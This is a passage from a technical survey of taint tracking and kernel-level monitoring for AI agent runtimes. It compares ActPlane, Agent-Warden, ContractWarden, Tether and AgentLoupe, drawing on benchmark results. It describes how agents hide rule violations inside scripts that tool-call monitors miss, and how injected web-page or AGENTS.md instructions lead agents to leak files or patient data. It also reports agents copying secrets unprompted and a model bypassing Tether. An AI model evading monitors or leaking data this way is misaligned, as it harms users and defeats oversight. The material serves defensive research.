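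*Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) brought this approach to Linux with Flume, in which a monitor program carries out most system calls for the programs it confines. Each process has a set of secrecy tags and a set of integrity tags. If a process's secrecy tags include the one for Bob's private data, Flume treats the process as having seen some of that data and stops it from passing anything to the network or to a process or file without the tag. Bob can therefore use a text editor he downloaded from a stranger without inspecting its code.

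The integrity tags in I_p record guarantees that hold for every input to the process. Krohn and colleagues give the example of an administrator who uses an editor to change a machine's startup script. Flume can require the editor to have a "vendor-certified" tag, which means it can read only certified files, including its own program file, libraries and settings. Flume checks each read as it happens, so nobody has to list these files in advance and none of them can be a hidden input.

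To test Flume, Krohn and colleagues adapted a wiki with 91,000 lines of code. They changed about 2% of the code and moved the security rules into a separate module of about a thousand lines. The adapted wiki was 43% slower at reading pages and 34% slower at writing them, mainly because Flume's monitor is a separate program. Neither Flume nor HiStar fully prevents timing leaks, in which one program varies its use of the processor and another measures the effect.

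Process labels suit a program like the converter, which reads a file, writes a file and exits. They over-taint it only slightly. For example, if the converter also wrote a log containing only the program's version number, the log would needlessly be labeled U.

A long-running program that serves many people has a bigger problem. The University of Washington's course notes on *HiStar* give the example of a web server that takes on Alice's secrecy tag to read her files. If the same process then reads Bob's files, it carries both tags and can't reply to either user without authority to declassify the other's data. Developers can avoid this by running a separate process for each user. An agent runtime with a single label for its whole process would have the same problem.

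*Laminar* (2009) describes the trade-off between tracking within a programming language, which gives no guarantees about files and network connections, and tracking in the operating system, which is inefficient for small pieces of data inside a program. Laminar uses one set of labels for both, but programmers have to mark the parts of their code that use labeled data, so it doesn't help with an existing converter. Recent systems for agents mostly return to labels in the operating system, which work with unmodified programs.

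### CodeQL and missing summaries

Static analysers look for dangerous flows in source code without running it. GitHub uses one, CodeQL, to scan projects for security flaws. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) explains how CodeQL's taint tracking treats code outside the project.

CodeQL follows data through assignments, function parameters and return values within the project's own code. It doesn't look inside functions from the language's standard library or third-party packages, because their code may be unavailable or there may be too much of it. Instead, it relies on handwritten summaries of these functions, and if a function has no summary, CodeQL tracks no data through calls to it. Cao and colleagues call the limit of what an analyser can follow its modelling boundary.

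Consider two lines of a program:

```
cleaned = tidy(input)
run_command(cleaned)
```

Suppose a program runs `cleaned = tidy(input)`, where *input* comes from a stranger and *tidy* comes from a package without a summary. CodeQL treats *cleaned* as untainted and raises no alarm, although *tidy* may only remove some spaces. TaintDroid's default for native functions would have kept the taint, because it copies the arguments' tags to the return value.

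By default, CodeQL deliberately does not assume that every unknown call passes taint on. That assumption would produce many more false alarms, and developers might stop reading the reports. The default is sensible for a tool that searches for bugs, since developers benefit from each bug it finds even if it misses others.

A function's summary can also be incomplete. It may omit some of the function's outputs, or apply only when the program calls the function in a certain way. When a language model rewrote vulnerable code in ordinary-looking ways without fixing it, CodeQL missed about a quarter of the flows it had previously detected, mostly inside functions that already had summaries. The tool declarations that PACE relies on can be incomplete in the same way.

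### Choosing a default for agents

Each system's default reflects its purpose. CodeQL helps developers find flaws, and libdft is a toolkit whose users decide what to track, so both can treat unknown data as clean. Perl, HiStar and Flume must stop an attacker who controls the input, so they treat unknown data as tainted or refuse the operation.

An agent runtime that guards payments and emails needs the more cautious default. Missed flows are especially dangerous there because an attacker who influences the agent can make it pass data through a program that has no summary.

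By default, Perl's taint mode marks anything a script reads back from a subprocess as tainted, which is safe for integrity, but it doesn't limit what the subprocess itself does. HiStar and Flume also limit the subprocess's actions, so they meet the soundness condition even for unexamined programs, at least for the channels they control.

| System and boundary | Default rule | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
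| Perl: external commands and files | Refuse tainted arguments; treat everything read back as tainted | Over-tainting |
| TaintDroid: Android's own native code | Give the result the tags of the arguments, unless a profile differs | Under-tainting when functions use objects |
| TaintDroid: native libraries from apps | Refuse to load them | Some apps don't work |
| TaintDroid: files and messages | One tag for the whole file or message | Over-tainting |
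| libdft: system calls | Remove tags from returned data, unless the tool's builder adds a rule | Under-tainting |
| libdft: other processes | Carry no tags, except through shared memory | Under-tainting |
| HiStar and Flume: the inside of a process | Assume that every input influenced every output | Over-tainting |
| CodeQL: library calls without a summary | Propagate nothing | Under-tainting |

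## How much do agent runtimes miss in practice?

No published study appears to have measured how often a deployed agent runtime loses a taint label in a subprocess. The closest evidence comes from two benchmarks published in 2026. One tests whether a monitor detects when a coding agent breaks a project's rules inside a script. The other measures how often agents copy passwords and keys to places where they don't belong.

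### What developers ask for

Before testing ActPlane, Zheng, Wu and colleagues studied which rules developers want coding agents to follow. They collected 84 instruction files from 64 popular repositories, favoring recent AI-agent projects. Language-model agents divided the files into statements and labeled each one, and human annotators checked a sample of 100. Of the 2,116 statements, 1,361 were policies, which require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

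The table sorts the policies by what a monitor would need in order to check them.

| What the monitor needs | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement about reasoning or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single event, such as a command | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| A record of earlier events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

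The last three rows add up to the 83% of policies that the paper calls observable in the system. That figure is a little misleading because it includes many code style rules, which an ordinary code checker can enforce. ActPlane can enforce the 607 policies in the last two rows, or 45%.

The 16% of policies that need a record of earlier events are spread across 81% of the repositories. A taint label is one such record. To stop data in .env from reaching the network, a monitor has to record which processes have read .env. But most of these policies concern workflow, such as running tests before a commit or updating the documentation after a change. When an agent translated all 607 policies into ActPlane rules, only 95 of them named a file as a source, and less than 1% of the checks concerned network operations. The demand for taint tracking is therefore much smaller than the 81% suggests, at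 least in these files. The study doesn't measure how often agents break the rules.

### The 190-trace comparison

To compare monitors, Zheng and colleagues picked 38 of the 607 policies, from 15 repositories. For each one, a coding agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote five traces, which are realistic sequences of prompts, file operations and commands. Two of the five comply with the policy but come close to breaking it or look as if they do. The other three break it in different ways:

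- In a direct violation, the forbidden operation is itself a tool call.
- In a script violation, the agent first writes the operation into a script and later runs the script.
- In a hidden violation, the operation is in some other file, and the command that sets it off looks unrelated.

This gives 76 compliant traces and 114 violations. An agent running on Qwen3.6-27B replayed each trace and could then take up to five more steps, with one of five monitors on. Three monitors check tool calls: a language model that allows or blocks each call, a set of text patterns, and FIDES. The other two are versions of ActPlane, which tracks labels in the operating system's kernel and so also covers subprocesses. The full version reports which rule the agent broke and how to comply, while the other returns only a generic refusal. A separate agent, which had no access to the correct answers, wrote the rules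 for every monitor except the language-model filter.

The score is called the decision compliance rate:

(TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

A true negative (TN) is a compliant trace that the monitor left alone, and a false positive (FP) is a compliant trace that it interfered with. A true positive (TP) is a violation where the monitor intervened and the agent learned of the violation and tried to comply. Every other violation is a false negative (FN), so a violation that the monitor blocked can still count as an FN if the agent didn't understand the refusal. A language model assigned these outcomes. The researchers reviewed its uncertain cases and 50 others chosen at random, and agreed with the assigned outcome every time.

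| Monitor | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Compliant traces left alone (of 76) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filter | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

A monitor that never intervened would score 40%, because it would leave all 76 compliant traces alone. The three tool-level monitors scored only 5 to 9 points higher. They handled over a third of the violations correctly or nearly correctly, but also interfered with about a third of the compliant traces.

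All the monitors performed similarly on direct violations, but the three tool-level monitors fell to nearly zero on hidden ones, because the tool call contains no sign of the forbidden operation. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) acknowledges this problem in Prempti, a guard for coding agents that checks tool calls as the agent declares them. If the agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives those two commands but no record of what the program does. Such monitors can miss a lot of activity. Sysdig, which sells kernel monitoring, reports about seven processes for every action in an agent's log, but doesn't explain how it got that figure.

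### Visibility and feedback

Unlike the tool-level monitors, the full version of ActPlane observes subprocesses and explains its refusals. The version without explanations makes it possible to separate the effects of these two advantages.

| Monitor | Violations detected | Agent complied after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-level monitors | 34–40% | – |
| ActPlane without explanations | 75.4% | 31.4% |
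| ActPlane | 77.2% | 97.7% |

Observing subprocesses roughly doubled the detection rate. Explanations hardly changed that rate, but they affected what the agent did next and account for the 22-point gap in correct decisions between the two versions of ActPlane.

For taint tracking, the detection rate is the more relevant measure. If a monitor stops a process that is about to upload a password, the password is safe whether or not the agent understands why. However, ActPlane can detect a violation without preventing it, because some rules only warn the agent. Across all 607 policies, two-thirds of the rule clauses only issued warnings.

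ActPlane interfered with 18 compliant traces when it gave explanations but with only one when it didn't, though both versions used the same tracking engine. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 false positives to overly broad rules. Those rules probably matched the same harmless actions in both versions, but without explanations the warnings never reached the agent, so the judge had no interference to count. If so, ActPlane's tracking is less precise than the 75 out of 76 suggests.

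Most of ActPlane's own misses also came from badly written rules. The researchers gave the rule-writing agent the evidence from the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to handle and let it revise its rules once. ActPlane then handled 26 of the 28 correctly. This is little evidence of how well the revised rules would work on new traces, because the agent had already seen evidence from the violations used to test them. But it does mean the kernel had recorded enough to catch nearly all of these violations.

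### Limits of the comparison

Zheng and colleagues built both the benchmark and the winning system. They sensibly hid the monitors and their rule language from the agent that wrote the traces. But they chose the mix of violations, and two-thirds of those are indirect, which a monitor of tool calls is bound to have trouble detecting. They took the categories of violation from reports on deployed coding agents but don't estimate how common each one is. If most real violations are direct, the tool-level monitors would score much closer to ActPlane.

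A second run, with DeepSeek V4 as both the agent and the judge, gave the same ranking, and ActPlane scored 77.4%. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on the choice of judge, but the run reused the same traces, so it can't reveal a bias in how the researchers designed them.

The 48.9% score for FIDES is particularly hard to interpret because it reflects both flows FIDES couldn't observe and rules it was never designed to enforce. Of the 38 policies, 18 depend on earlier events, often on their order. The trust and secrecy labels in FIDES can't express a condition like "the tests have passed since the last edit", so it would fail on such a policy even if the agent ran every command as a direct tool call. To measure only the effect of unobserved flows, a benchmark would have to use only rules about untrusted or secret data.

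Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on 361 workplace tasks from the OpenAgentSafety benchmark, where completing the task means doing something unsafe, such as leaking credentials. These tasks are closer to what taint tracking is for. Without a monitor, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane prevented 78 of these and missed 28. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the misses were harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane doesn't evaluate. In others, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database through a separate service that ActPlane didn't monitor. Moving the monitor into the kernel reduces hidden effects but doesn't eliminate them.

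### Secrets in ordinary work

Secrets can also spread without any attack. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave agents 147 office and programming tasks and eight tool servers, including ones for files, databases, web pages and shell commands. They planted fake passwords and access keys in the data and searched later tool calls for exact copies. In one run, the user asked GPT-5.4 to update a database to match a staff directory on a web page, and the agent also copied the access keys from the page into the database.

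Some tasks, such as "copy everything", can't be done without moving the secrets. In tasks where the secrets could have been left out, GPT-5.2, the best of five models, still copied one in 11.5% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7, the worst, did so in 41.3%. The route the data took predicted copying better than the choice of model did. Counting all tasks, GPT-5.4 copied secrets in 74.4% of the runs that moved data from a browser to local storage, but never in those where it came across a secret while doing something else. Detailed redaction instructions cut GPT-5.4's avoidable copying from 13.9% to 0.3% of runs, but cut MiniMax-M2.7's overall copying by only about half.

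Li, Sun and colleagues also built a taint guard, which blocks the agent from writing values that came from a registered source. They ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 387 combinations of a task and a set of planted data. A tool received a secret it shouldn't have in 40.1% of runs without the guard and 4.7% of runs with it.

With the guard, the rate was zero for eight of the nine kinds of risky data flow. For the ninth, data moving from the browser to local storage, it was 46.2% (18 of 39 runs). In those runs, secrets had also entered through a tool that fetches web pages, and nobody had registered that tool's responses as a source. libdft has the same weakness when a tool builder overlooks a source.

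The drop from 40.1% to 4.7% is an unreliable measure of the guard's effect because the two sets of runs were collected three months apart with different software versions, and 345 of the 387 pairs had different task wording. A later, better-controlled test covered only the browser route, using 39 pairs of runs on the same day with identical prompts. The guard blocked 49 attempts to write a secret, and the rate fell from 79.5% to 51.3%. The 95% confidence interval for that 28-point drop is 11 to 49 points, so the guard probably helps on this route but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

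In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Sun and colleagues described the guard as a simulation replayed over all 3,615 runs of the main benchmark. They reported that unsafe writes fell to zero for four of the five models, with no loss of useful work on the tasks that didn't require copying secrets. They have since withdrawn all of these claims. The evidence came from live runs with one model, and they found nothing in their data or code that reproduces the other figures. This leaves no evidence about how the guard works with other models.

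The zeros for the other eight routes mean only that no secrets were counted in the arguments the tools received. The measure doesn't cover what a file or database contains afterwards. A shell command can run a script that copies a password from one file to another, and the password would never appear in an argument. The guard's results therefore provide very little evidence about data that moves inside a subprocess.

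### Why marker strings undercount flows

MCPHunt's planted secrets are marker strings, unique pieces of text that a tester puts into the data and later searches for. If a marker turns up somewhere, the data almost certainly got there, since a long random string won't appear by chance. But like ZeptoClaw's text matching, searching for markers misses data that changes form before it arrives.

One of Cai and colleagues' test scenarios exploits this weakness with a web page that contains a hidden instruction to reword a confidential patient note and put it in a research memo. The memo then reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment without repeating any of the original text. Encoding has a similar effect. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports three leaks that the original detector missed and later decoding revealed.

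*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of privacy leaks in systems of several agents, compares ways of detecting leaks on 1,000 pieces of recorded activity.

| Detection method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Marker strings | 1.000 | 0.080 |
| Marker strings and known formats, such as card numbers | 0.989 | 0.180 |
| Both, plus a language-model judge | 0.952 | 0.934 |

Searching for marker strings raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the leaks, partly because the benchmark plants only some of its secrets as markers. The others are realistic numbers or ordinary statements, which a marker search can't find. The 8% therefore doesn't measure how often markers get lost on the way.

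MCPHunt provides a check on that, because all its secrets are exact strings. Li, Sun and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read a random sample of 150 runs in which an agent had read a secret and the search had found nothing. The model flagged 12, or 8%. Four revealed part of a secret, and the other eight only mentioned what kind of secret there was or where to find it. This is a much smaller problem than in AgentLeak, although a single model made the judgements and may have missed some leaks.

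The difference probably comes from the type of data. An access key is useless unless every character is right, so an agent that passes one on usually copies it exactly. A diagnosis or a sales forecast is just as sensitive when reworded. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared exact matching with annotations based on meaning, and also found that exact matching undercounts leaks that an attacker could use.

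The undercount is probably worse for subprocesses, because agents often run a program to change data. If the program transforms a secret where the runtime can't observe it, the runtime loses the label and the tester can no longer find the marker, so the test records a clean run even though tracking failed. In the supplier example, the converter would leave a marker in the sales address intact, but a currency conversion would change a marker price.

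## Can the operating system follow data through subprocesses?

The operating system can follow much of the data. An ordinary program can't open a file, start another program or connect to a network without making a system call to the kernel, and the call is the same whether it comes from an agent runtime, a script or a job that starts hours later. A tracker in the kernel can therefore record that the converter read notes.txt and wrote table.csv, the two facts the agent runtime lacked.

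HiStar and Flume already tracked labels at the operating-system level. In 2026, several groups built trackers for agents that run on standard Linux, and most of these trackers use eBPF.

### eBPF

eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) lets an administrator run small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel's own code. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, describes how it works. The administrator compiles a program and loads it into the kernel. A part of the kernel called the verifier checks that the program will finish and will stay within the memory it may use, and rejects it otherwise. The kernel then attaches the program to a hook, which is a particular point in its own code, such as the point where it is about to open a file. The program runs every time the kernel reaches the hook.

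An eBPF program can keep data between runs in a map, a table in kernel memory. A taint tracker can store its labels in such a map.

The type of hook determines whether a tracker can block an operation. Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks run before a sensitive operation, and a program attached to one can block it. Tracepoints and kprobes only let a program observe, so a tracker that uses only these can report a leak or kill the process afterwards, but it can't block the operation.

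The verifier also limits how much a tracker can compute. It rejects unbounded loops and limits each program's stack to 512 bytes. A tracker can easily combine two labels within these limits, but it can't judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

### Agent-Warden's four rules

Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues, uses eBPF to record flows between processes and files. It doesn't block anything. Each process and file has a single mark, 0 or 1, where 1 means that the monitored agent may have influenced it. Four rules spread the mark:

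1. **Parent to child.** A new process gets its parent's mark and keeps it when it switches to a different program.
2. **Process to file.** When a marked process writes to a file, the file gets the mark.
3. **File to process.** When a process reads a marked file, the process gets the mark, even if the agent didn't start it.
4. **Exiting child to parent.** When a marked child exits, its parent gets the mark.

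The fourth rule is deliberately cautious, since the parent may never have used anything the child produced. Cui and colleagues included it so that short-lived helper programs stay connected to the agent that caused them. It also helps compensate for the fact that Agent-Warden doesn't track pipes, which usually carry a child's printed output to the parent.

Agent-Warden applies a rule only after the operation has succeeded, so a failed read doesn't mark anything. It attaches a file's mark to the **inode**, the kernel's record of the file, which stays the same when the file's name changes.

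The four rules reduce to one formula. Let τ(t) be a row of zeros and ones, one for each process and file, giving the marks before event t. Let C(t) be a table with a 1 in row i and column j if event t moves information from item i to item j, and zeros elsewhere. Then

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

The symbol ⊗ is matrix multiplication with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition, and ∨ is entrywise OR. In words, an item is marked after an event if it was marked before or if the event brought it information from a marked item, so events never remove marks.

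Each event moves information from one item i to another item j, so the kernel doesn't have to multiply any matrices. The tracker replaces j's taint, τⱼ, with τⱼ ∨ τᵢ, which is Denning's join for a two-level lattice.

### The converter under kernel labels

To apply the formula to the supplier example, suppose the mark means "untrusted" and the agent runtime marked notes.txt when it saved the web page there. The runtime starts unmarked, like the model's context in FIDES.

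| Event in step 3 | Runtime | notes.txt | Converter | table.csv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime starts the converter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Converter reads notes.txt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Converter writes table.csv | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Converter exits | 1 | 1 | ended | 1 |

For the read, the only 1 in C is in the row for notes.txt and the column for the converter. Before the read, the marks τ are (0, 1, 0, 0), so τ ⊗ C is (0, 0, 1, 0). Combining τ and τ ⊗ C with OR gives (0, 1, 1, 0).

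The file table.csv now has the label that the agent runtime failed to assign. If the runtime looks up this label in step 4, it can treat the text as untrusted and refuse the email. A second agent, or the same agent in a later session, can also look up the label.

The last row of the table is a problem because rule 4 marks the runtime when the converter exits. From then on, every file the runtime writes and every program it starts also gets the mark. This mark acts like the basic planner's context label, except that it lasts as long as the process and covers every conversation the process handles.

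Agent-Warden instead marks the agent's own process at the beginning, so everything the agent writes is marked, including a file that contains only the user's words. This helps an investigator see what an agent may have affected. But it can't enforce the policy on the email's recipient, because the supplier's page and the user's price list would have the same mark.

### The renamed-file test

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden on a data flow that leaves the agent's process tree. The agent started a script, which wrote a temporary file and had another program rename it. A monitoring script, which the agent had not started, then ran a program to read the renamed file and later wrote to its own log.

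Langfuse, a platform that collects traces from inside an agent's application, also recorded the run. Its trace contained the agent's own events but nothing connecting the renamed file to the program that read it. Agent-Warden recorded the whole chain because the mark stayed on the inode when the file was renamed and then passed to the program that read the file. In the measured workload, one such read came tens of seconds after the agent had finished its main work.

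Langfuse can connect separate programs if each one passes on a trace identifier, but an unmodified script doesn't pass one on, and a file doesn't carry the identifier to the program that reads it.

Cui and colleagues repeated the test 30 times in each of four configurations, combining two types of processor with two ways of storing marks. One stores them in a table indexed by process number, where old entries must be cleared carefully because Linux reuses the numbers. The other attaches each mark to the kernel's record of the process or file, so the mark disappears when the record does. Every run produced the expected chain.

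The perfect score is good evidence that the software follows its four rules, but it provides little evidence of how well those rules suit real agents. The researchers wrote the workload to produce a known chain and didn't measure how often Agent-Warden marks files that the agent hasn't influenced.

In a speed test of 1,000 cycles of starting programs and reading, writing and renaming files, Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the total time. On the faster machine, the added time was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

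### ActPlane's labels and rules

ActPlane, whose detection results appear in the previous section, can tell sources apart and can also block. Zheng and colleagues give every process, file and network endpoint a 64-bit mask, a row of 64 zeros and ones in which each position stands for one label. The join of two masks is their bitwise OR. If the last position stands for data from .env and the one before it for data from the web, then a process that has read both kinds has

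0001 OR 0010 = 0011

in its last four positions. An OR is one of the cheapest operations a processor has, which suits a check that may run thousands of times a second.

A rule in ActPlane names a source, an operation and an effect. It can also have a condition, and a reason that the agent will receive. One rule might block network connections by any process with the .env label. There are three effects:

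- *Block* refuses the operation before it happens.
- *Kill* terminates the process after the operation.
- *Notify* lets the operation proceed and sends the agent a message.

The difference between block and kill matters a lot for a leak, because data that has left the machine can't be recalled.

The conditions can depend on the order of events. For example, one project requires its tests to pass before a commit, so ActPlane kills the commit unless the test program has run and exited successfully since the last change to a source file. The kernel engine checks this by updating a small amount of state at each event, so it never has to search a log.

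Rules belong to **policy domains**, each of which covers a process and its descendants. If D is a domain, then

policy(D) = policy(parent of D) + local rules of D

An agent can add rules for itself and its sub-agents but can't remove or weaken those it inherits. The kernel checks new rules, and this check also stops an agent from weakening an inherited rule indirectly by creating a label that would satisfy one of the rule's exceptions. These protections only apply to rules loaded before the agent started. If an attacker influences the agent while it writes its own rules, those rules may be useless.

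### Connections that are already open

A tracker that checks a process only when it opens a network connection will miss a secret that the process reads later and sends over that connection. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking when a process creates a network socket, when it connects and whenever it sends data.

ContractWarden, from the Agent-Warden team, enforces a person's choice of "allow", "deny" or "no egress" for each protected file. "No egress" lets a program read the file but then blocks network access for that program and any process that later gets data from it. The restriction spreads between processes through files, pipes and local sockets. Because ContractWarden tracks pipes directly, it doesn't need Agent-Warden's fourth rule, and a restricted child process doesn't restrict its parent when it exits.

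The launcher also keeps each new task from running until the policy is in place. Otherwise the task could briefly run unmonitored and read a protected file.

ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests. ActPlane passed only 9 of the 19 tests outright, partly because it had no check at the moment of sending. However, ActPlane was designed for a different purpose, and the tests came from ContractWarden's own list of threats.

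### How much kernel tracking slows a computer down

The published overheads for ActPlane differ by a factor of almost a hundred.

| System and tester | Workload | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues | Replay of 68 agent actions, 32 rules | 1.9% |
| ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues | Building the Linux kernel, 32 rules | 6.5% |
| ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues | The most demanding setting, 100 rules | up to 8.4% |
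| ActPlane, by Cui and colleagues | File benchmarks, virtual machine | 33–61% |
| ActPlane, by Cui and colleagues | File benchmarks, physical machine | 137–179% |
| ContractWarden, by Cui and colleagues | File benchmarks, virtual machine | 12–13% |
| ContractWarden, by Cui and colleagues | File benchmarks, physical machine | 36–62% |

These figures are compatible. A kernel tracker adds a small delay to each operation, and the file benchmarks do little except open, read and close files. Zheng and colleagues found that opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane and 13.4 with 100 rules. That is 23 times as long, but the extra 13 microseconds or so are negligible for an agent that waits several seconds for each reply from its model. The percentages are higher on the physical machine because it is faster, so the same delay is a larger share of a shorter run.

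For most agents, the relevant figures are those from agent workloads and software builds. An agent that repeatedly searches a huge project would fall somewhere in between. Zheng and colleagues measured only runs in which no rule fired, so their figures exclude the overhead of handling violations.

### Tether

The trackers so far update labels while a program is changing the real computer. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, run each shell command on a trial basis first and keep its changes only if the policy allows everything it did. For the converter, this works as follows:

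1. Tether starts the converter in a temporary layer over the file system. The converter can read the existing files, but anything it writes goes into the layer.
2. A tracing program records the converter's system calls. A local proxy holds any network request until the policy has approved it.
3. Tether translates the system calls into a few abstract actions, such as *read*, *copy* and *upload*.
4. The policy engine checks each action and updates the labels.
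5. If every action passes, Tether copies the changes to the real file system. If not, it discards the layer.

The translation in the third step depends on which files a process has read before it writes. If it has read none, Tether treats the output as coming from the model's context. If it has read one, the action is a copy, and if it has read several, it is a concatenation. With σ(x) for the label of file x, and leaving out a term for the destination folder, the rules are

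copy from a to d: σ(d) becomes σ(a)

concatenation of a and b into d: σ(d) becomes σ(a) ⊔ σ(b)

When a process prints text, Tether joins the labels of all the files the process has read to the context label, because the text may contain data from any of them. The converter has read only notes.txt, so table.csv gets the label U. If the converter prints a message, the context label also rises to U. Both labels are correct under the soundness condition.

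The published copy rule gives the new file the source file's label but not the context's, so words that the model typed into the command itself don't affect the new file's label. The context label still applies to later actions in the session, and Sistla and colleagues' policies check it before an upload.

#### What the proofs cover

Tether's policy engine is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved general properties of the engine, for example that a rejected action leaves all labels unchanged and that no added rule can override a required policy. They also proved seven guarantees for the policy they used in their tests. One is that no permitted sequence of actions, however long, puts data labeled secret into the model's context.

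These proofs start from the abstract actions, so they would still hold if the translation from system calls missed a flow. The engine's results would then be correct only for an incomplete list of actions. PACE is limited by the same dependence on complete inputs, although Tether gets its list from observation instead of declarations.

The researchers therefore tested the translation separately. They generated random chains of file operations with known flows, carried them out in many ways and compared the resulting labels with the correct ones. They also had a language model try to get past an early version, and it succeeded in 40% of its attempts. One cause was that Tether didn't track hard links, which give the same file a second name. After two rounds of fixes, none of the model's attempts succeeded.

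#### Evaluation

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of software and system administration tasks. In the attack runs, the agent also pursued a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5.

| Monitor | Attacks stopped (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
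| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode didn't detect attacks inside scripts because it checks the command, not what the script does when it runs. Tether's design gives it an advantage here.

The perfect score warrants more caution because it covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, which excludes background processes and databases. It also excludes attacks that depend on meaning, such as a harmful change to a program the agent is allowed to edit. Tether can block background processes and databases, but that would stop a lot of normal development work.

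The policy is also tuned to the benchmark, because Sistla and colleagues had a language model revise it repeatedly on benchmark runs until it kept its guarantees without blocking too many harmless runs. On new tasks, it would probably raise more false alarms and perhaps miss some attacks. Sistla and colleagues give no figure for overhead, but they acknowledge that the tracing program slowed the experiments considerably.

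### The missing link to the prompt

The kernel can record that process 1002 wrote to a file, but not whether the user asked for the write, which tool call led to it, or whether a web page suggested it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether adding a scheduled job is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it.

The same gap affects the supplier email. If the runtime sends it over an encrypted connection, the kernel records a labeled process sending data to a mail server. The kernel can't distinguish the recipient's address from the body, so the agent runtime must still enforce any policy that allows an untrusted body but not an untrusted recipient.

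Several systems try to connect the two levels. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, read the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the encryption library handles them as plain text. They then match these messages to kernel events in three ways:

- The process belongs to the agent's family tree.
- The event happens within a short time of the model's reply, usually 100 to 500 milliseconds.
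- A file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour. In one test, a project's instructions led an agent to a page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. The average overhead was 2.9%.

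Matching tool calls to processes by time and text can produce a wrong link when an agent runs several things at once. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) therefore connects a tool call to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits, and labels the connection as inferred rather than causal. This avoids some wrong links, but if the monitor missed the true process and recorded a similar one, the similar one can look like the only candidate.

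Such misses are common when a monitor samples at intervals. Wong and Chen started child processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. ExecWeave's portable collector, which doesn't use kernel hooks, detected 18 of 30 when it sampled every 20 milliseconds and none when it sampled every 500. It also added between 62% and 409% to the running time of three test workloads. Kernel hooks avoid the sampling problem because they run at every event.

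When an agent sends a new prompt to the model, AgentLoupe's eBPF program assigns the prompt a number, which then passes to processes, files and sockets much as a taint label does. In one test, an agent set up a job that the system's scheduler later ran outside the agent's family of processes. AgentLoupe traced the job back to the model exchange that had created it. AgentSight would have lost the connection because the job had no process link to the agent and ran long after the time limit.

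In another test, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a project's AGENTS.md file, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe gives each new prompt its own number and links it to the earlier one, so the two sessions stay separate but connected. It added between 4.5% and 8.0% overhead on three coding tasks. Only these two cases support its accuracy, and Bao and colleagues say they haven't yet measured how often it over-taints or under-taints.

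AgentLoupe can identify the exchange involved, but not which words in the prompt mattered. If the prompt contains both the user's request and a stranger's web page, AgentLoupe can't show which one was responsible.

### Flows the kernel doesn't record

Kernel hooks cover the common ways of moving data, but there are several others.

**Shared and mapped memory.** A program can ask the kernel to map a file into its memory, and then read and change the contents without a system call for each access. Two processes can share memory in the same way. Agent-Warden doesn't track mapped files. CamFlow, an older recorder for whole Linux systems, assumes that information always flows between a process and any memory it shares. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), which builds on CamFlow, acknowledges that this assumption can produce false positives. Tether blocks access to shared memory,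 which is safer but stops programs that need it.

Linux's io_uring interface for asynchronous input and output lets a program queue many requests and collect the results later, bypassing the usual read and write calls. Agent-Warden misses data transferred this way, and Tether blocks the interface.

Agent-Warden attaches a file's label to the inode in memory. If memory runs short, the kernel may drop its cached copy of the inode, and the label is lost while the file stays on disk. A restart has the same effect. In the supplier example, table.csv could be unlabeled again the next morning. Saving the label in the file's attributes, as TaintDroid did, would prevent this but add some time to each update.

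A local kernel can record that a program contacted a remote tool server, but not what the server did with the data. If the server stores a secret and later returns it to another agent, the second agent's machine has no taint label for it.

The kernel doesn't record which inputs a process used to produce each output, so it can't label the rows of a database separately.

All these systems also assume that the attacker has not taken over the kernel or gained the privileges to unload the monitor, since either could make the labels unreliable.

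### Why whole-process labels over-taint

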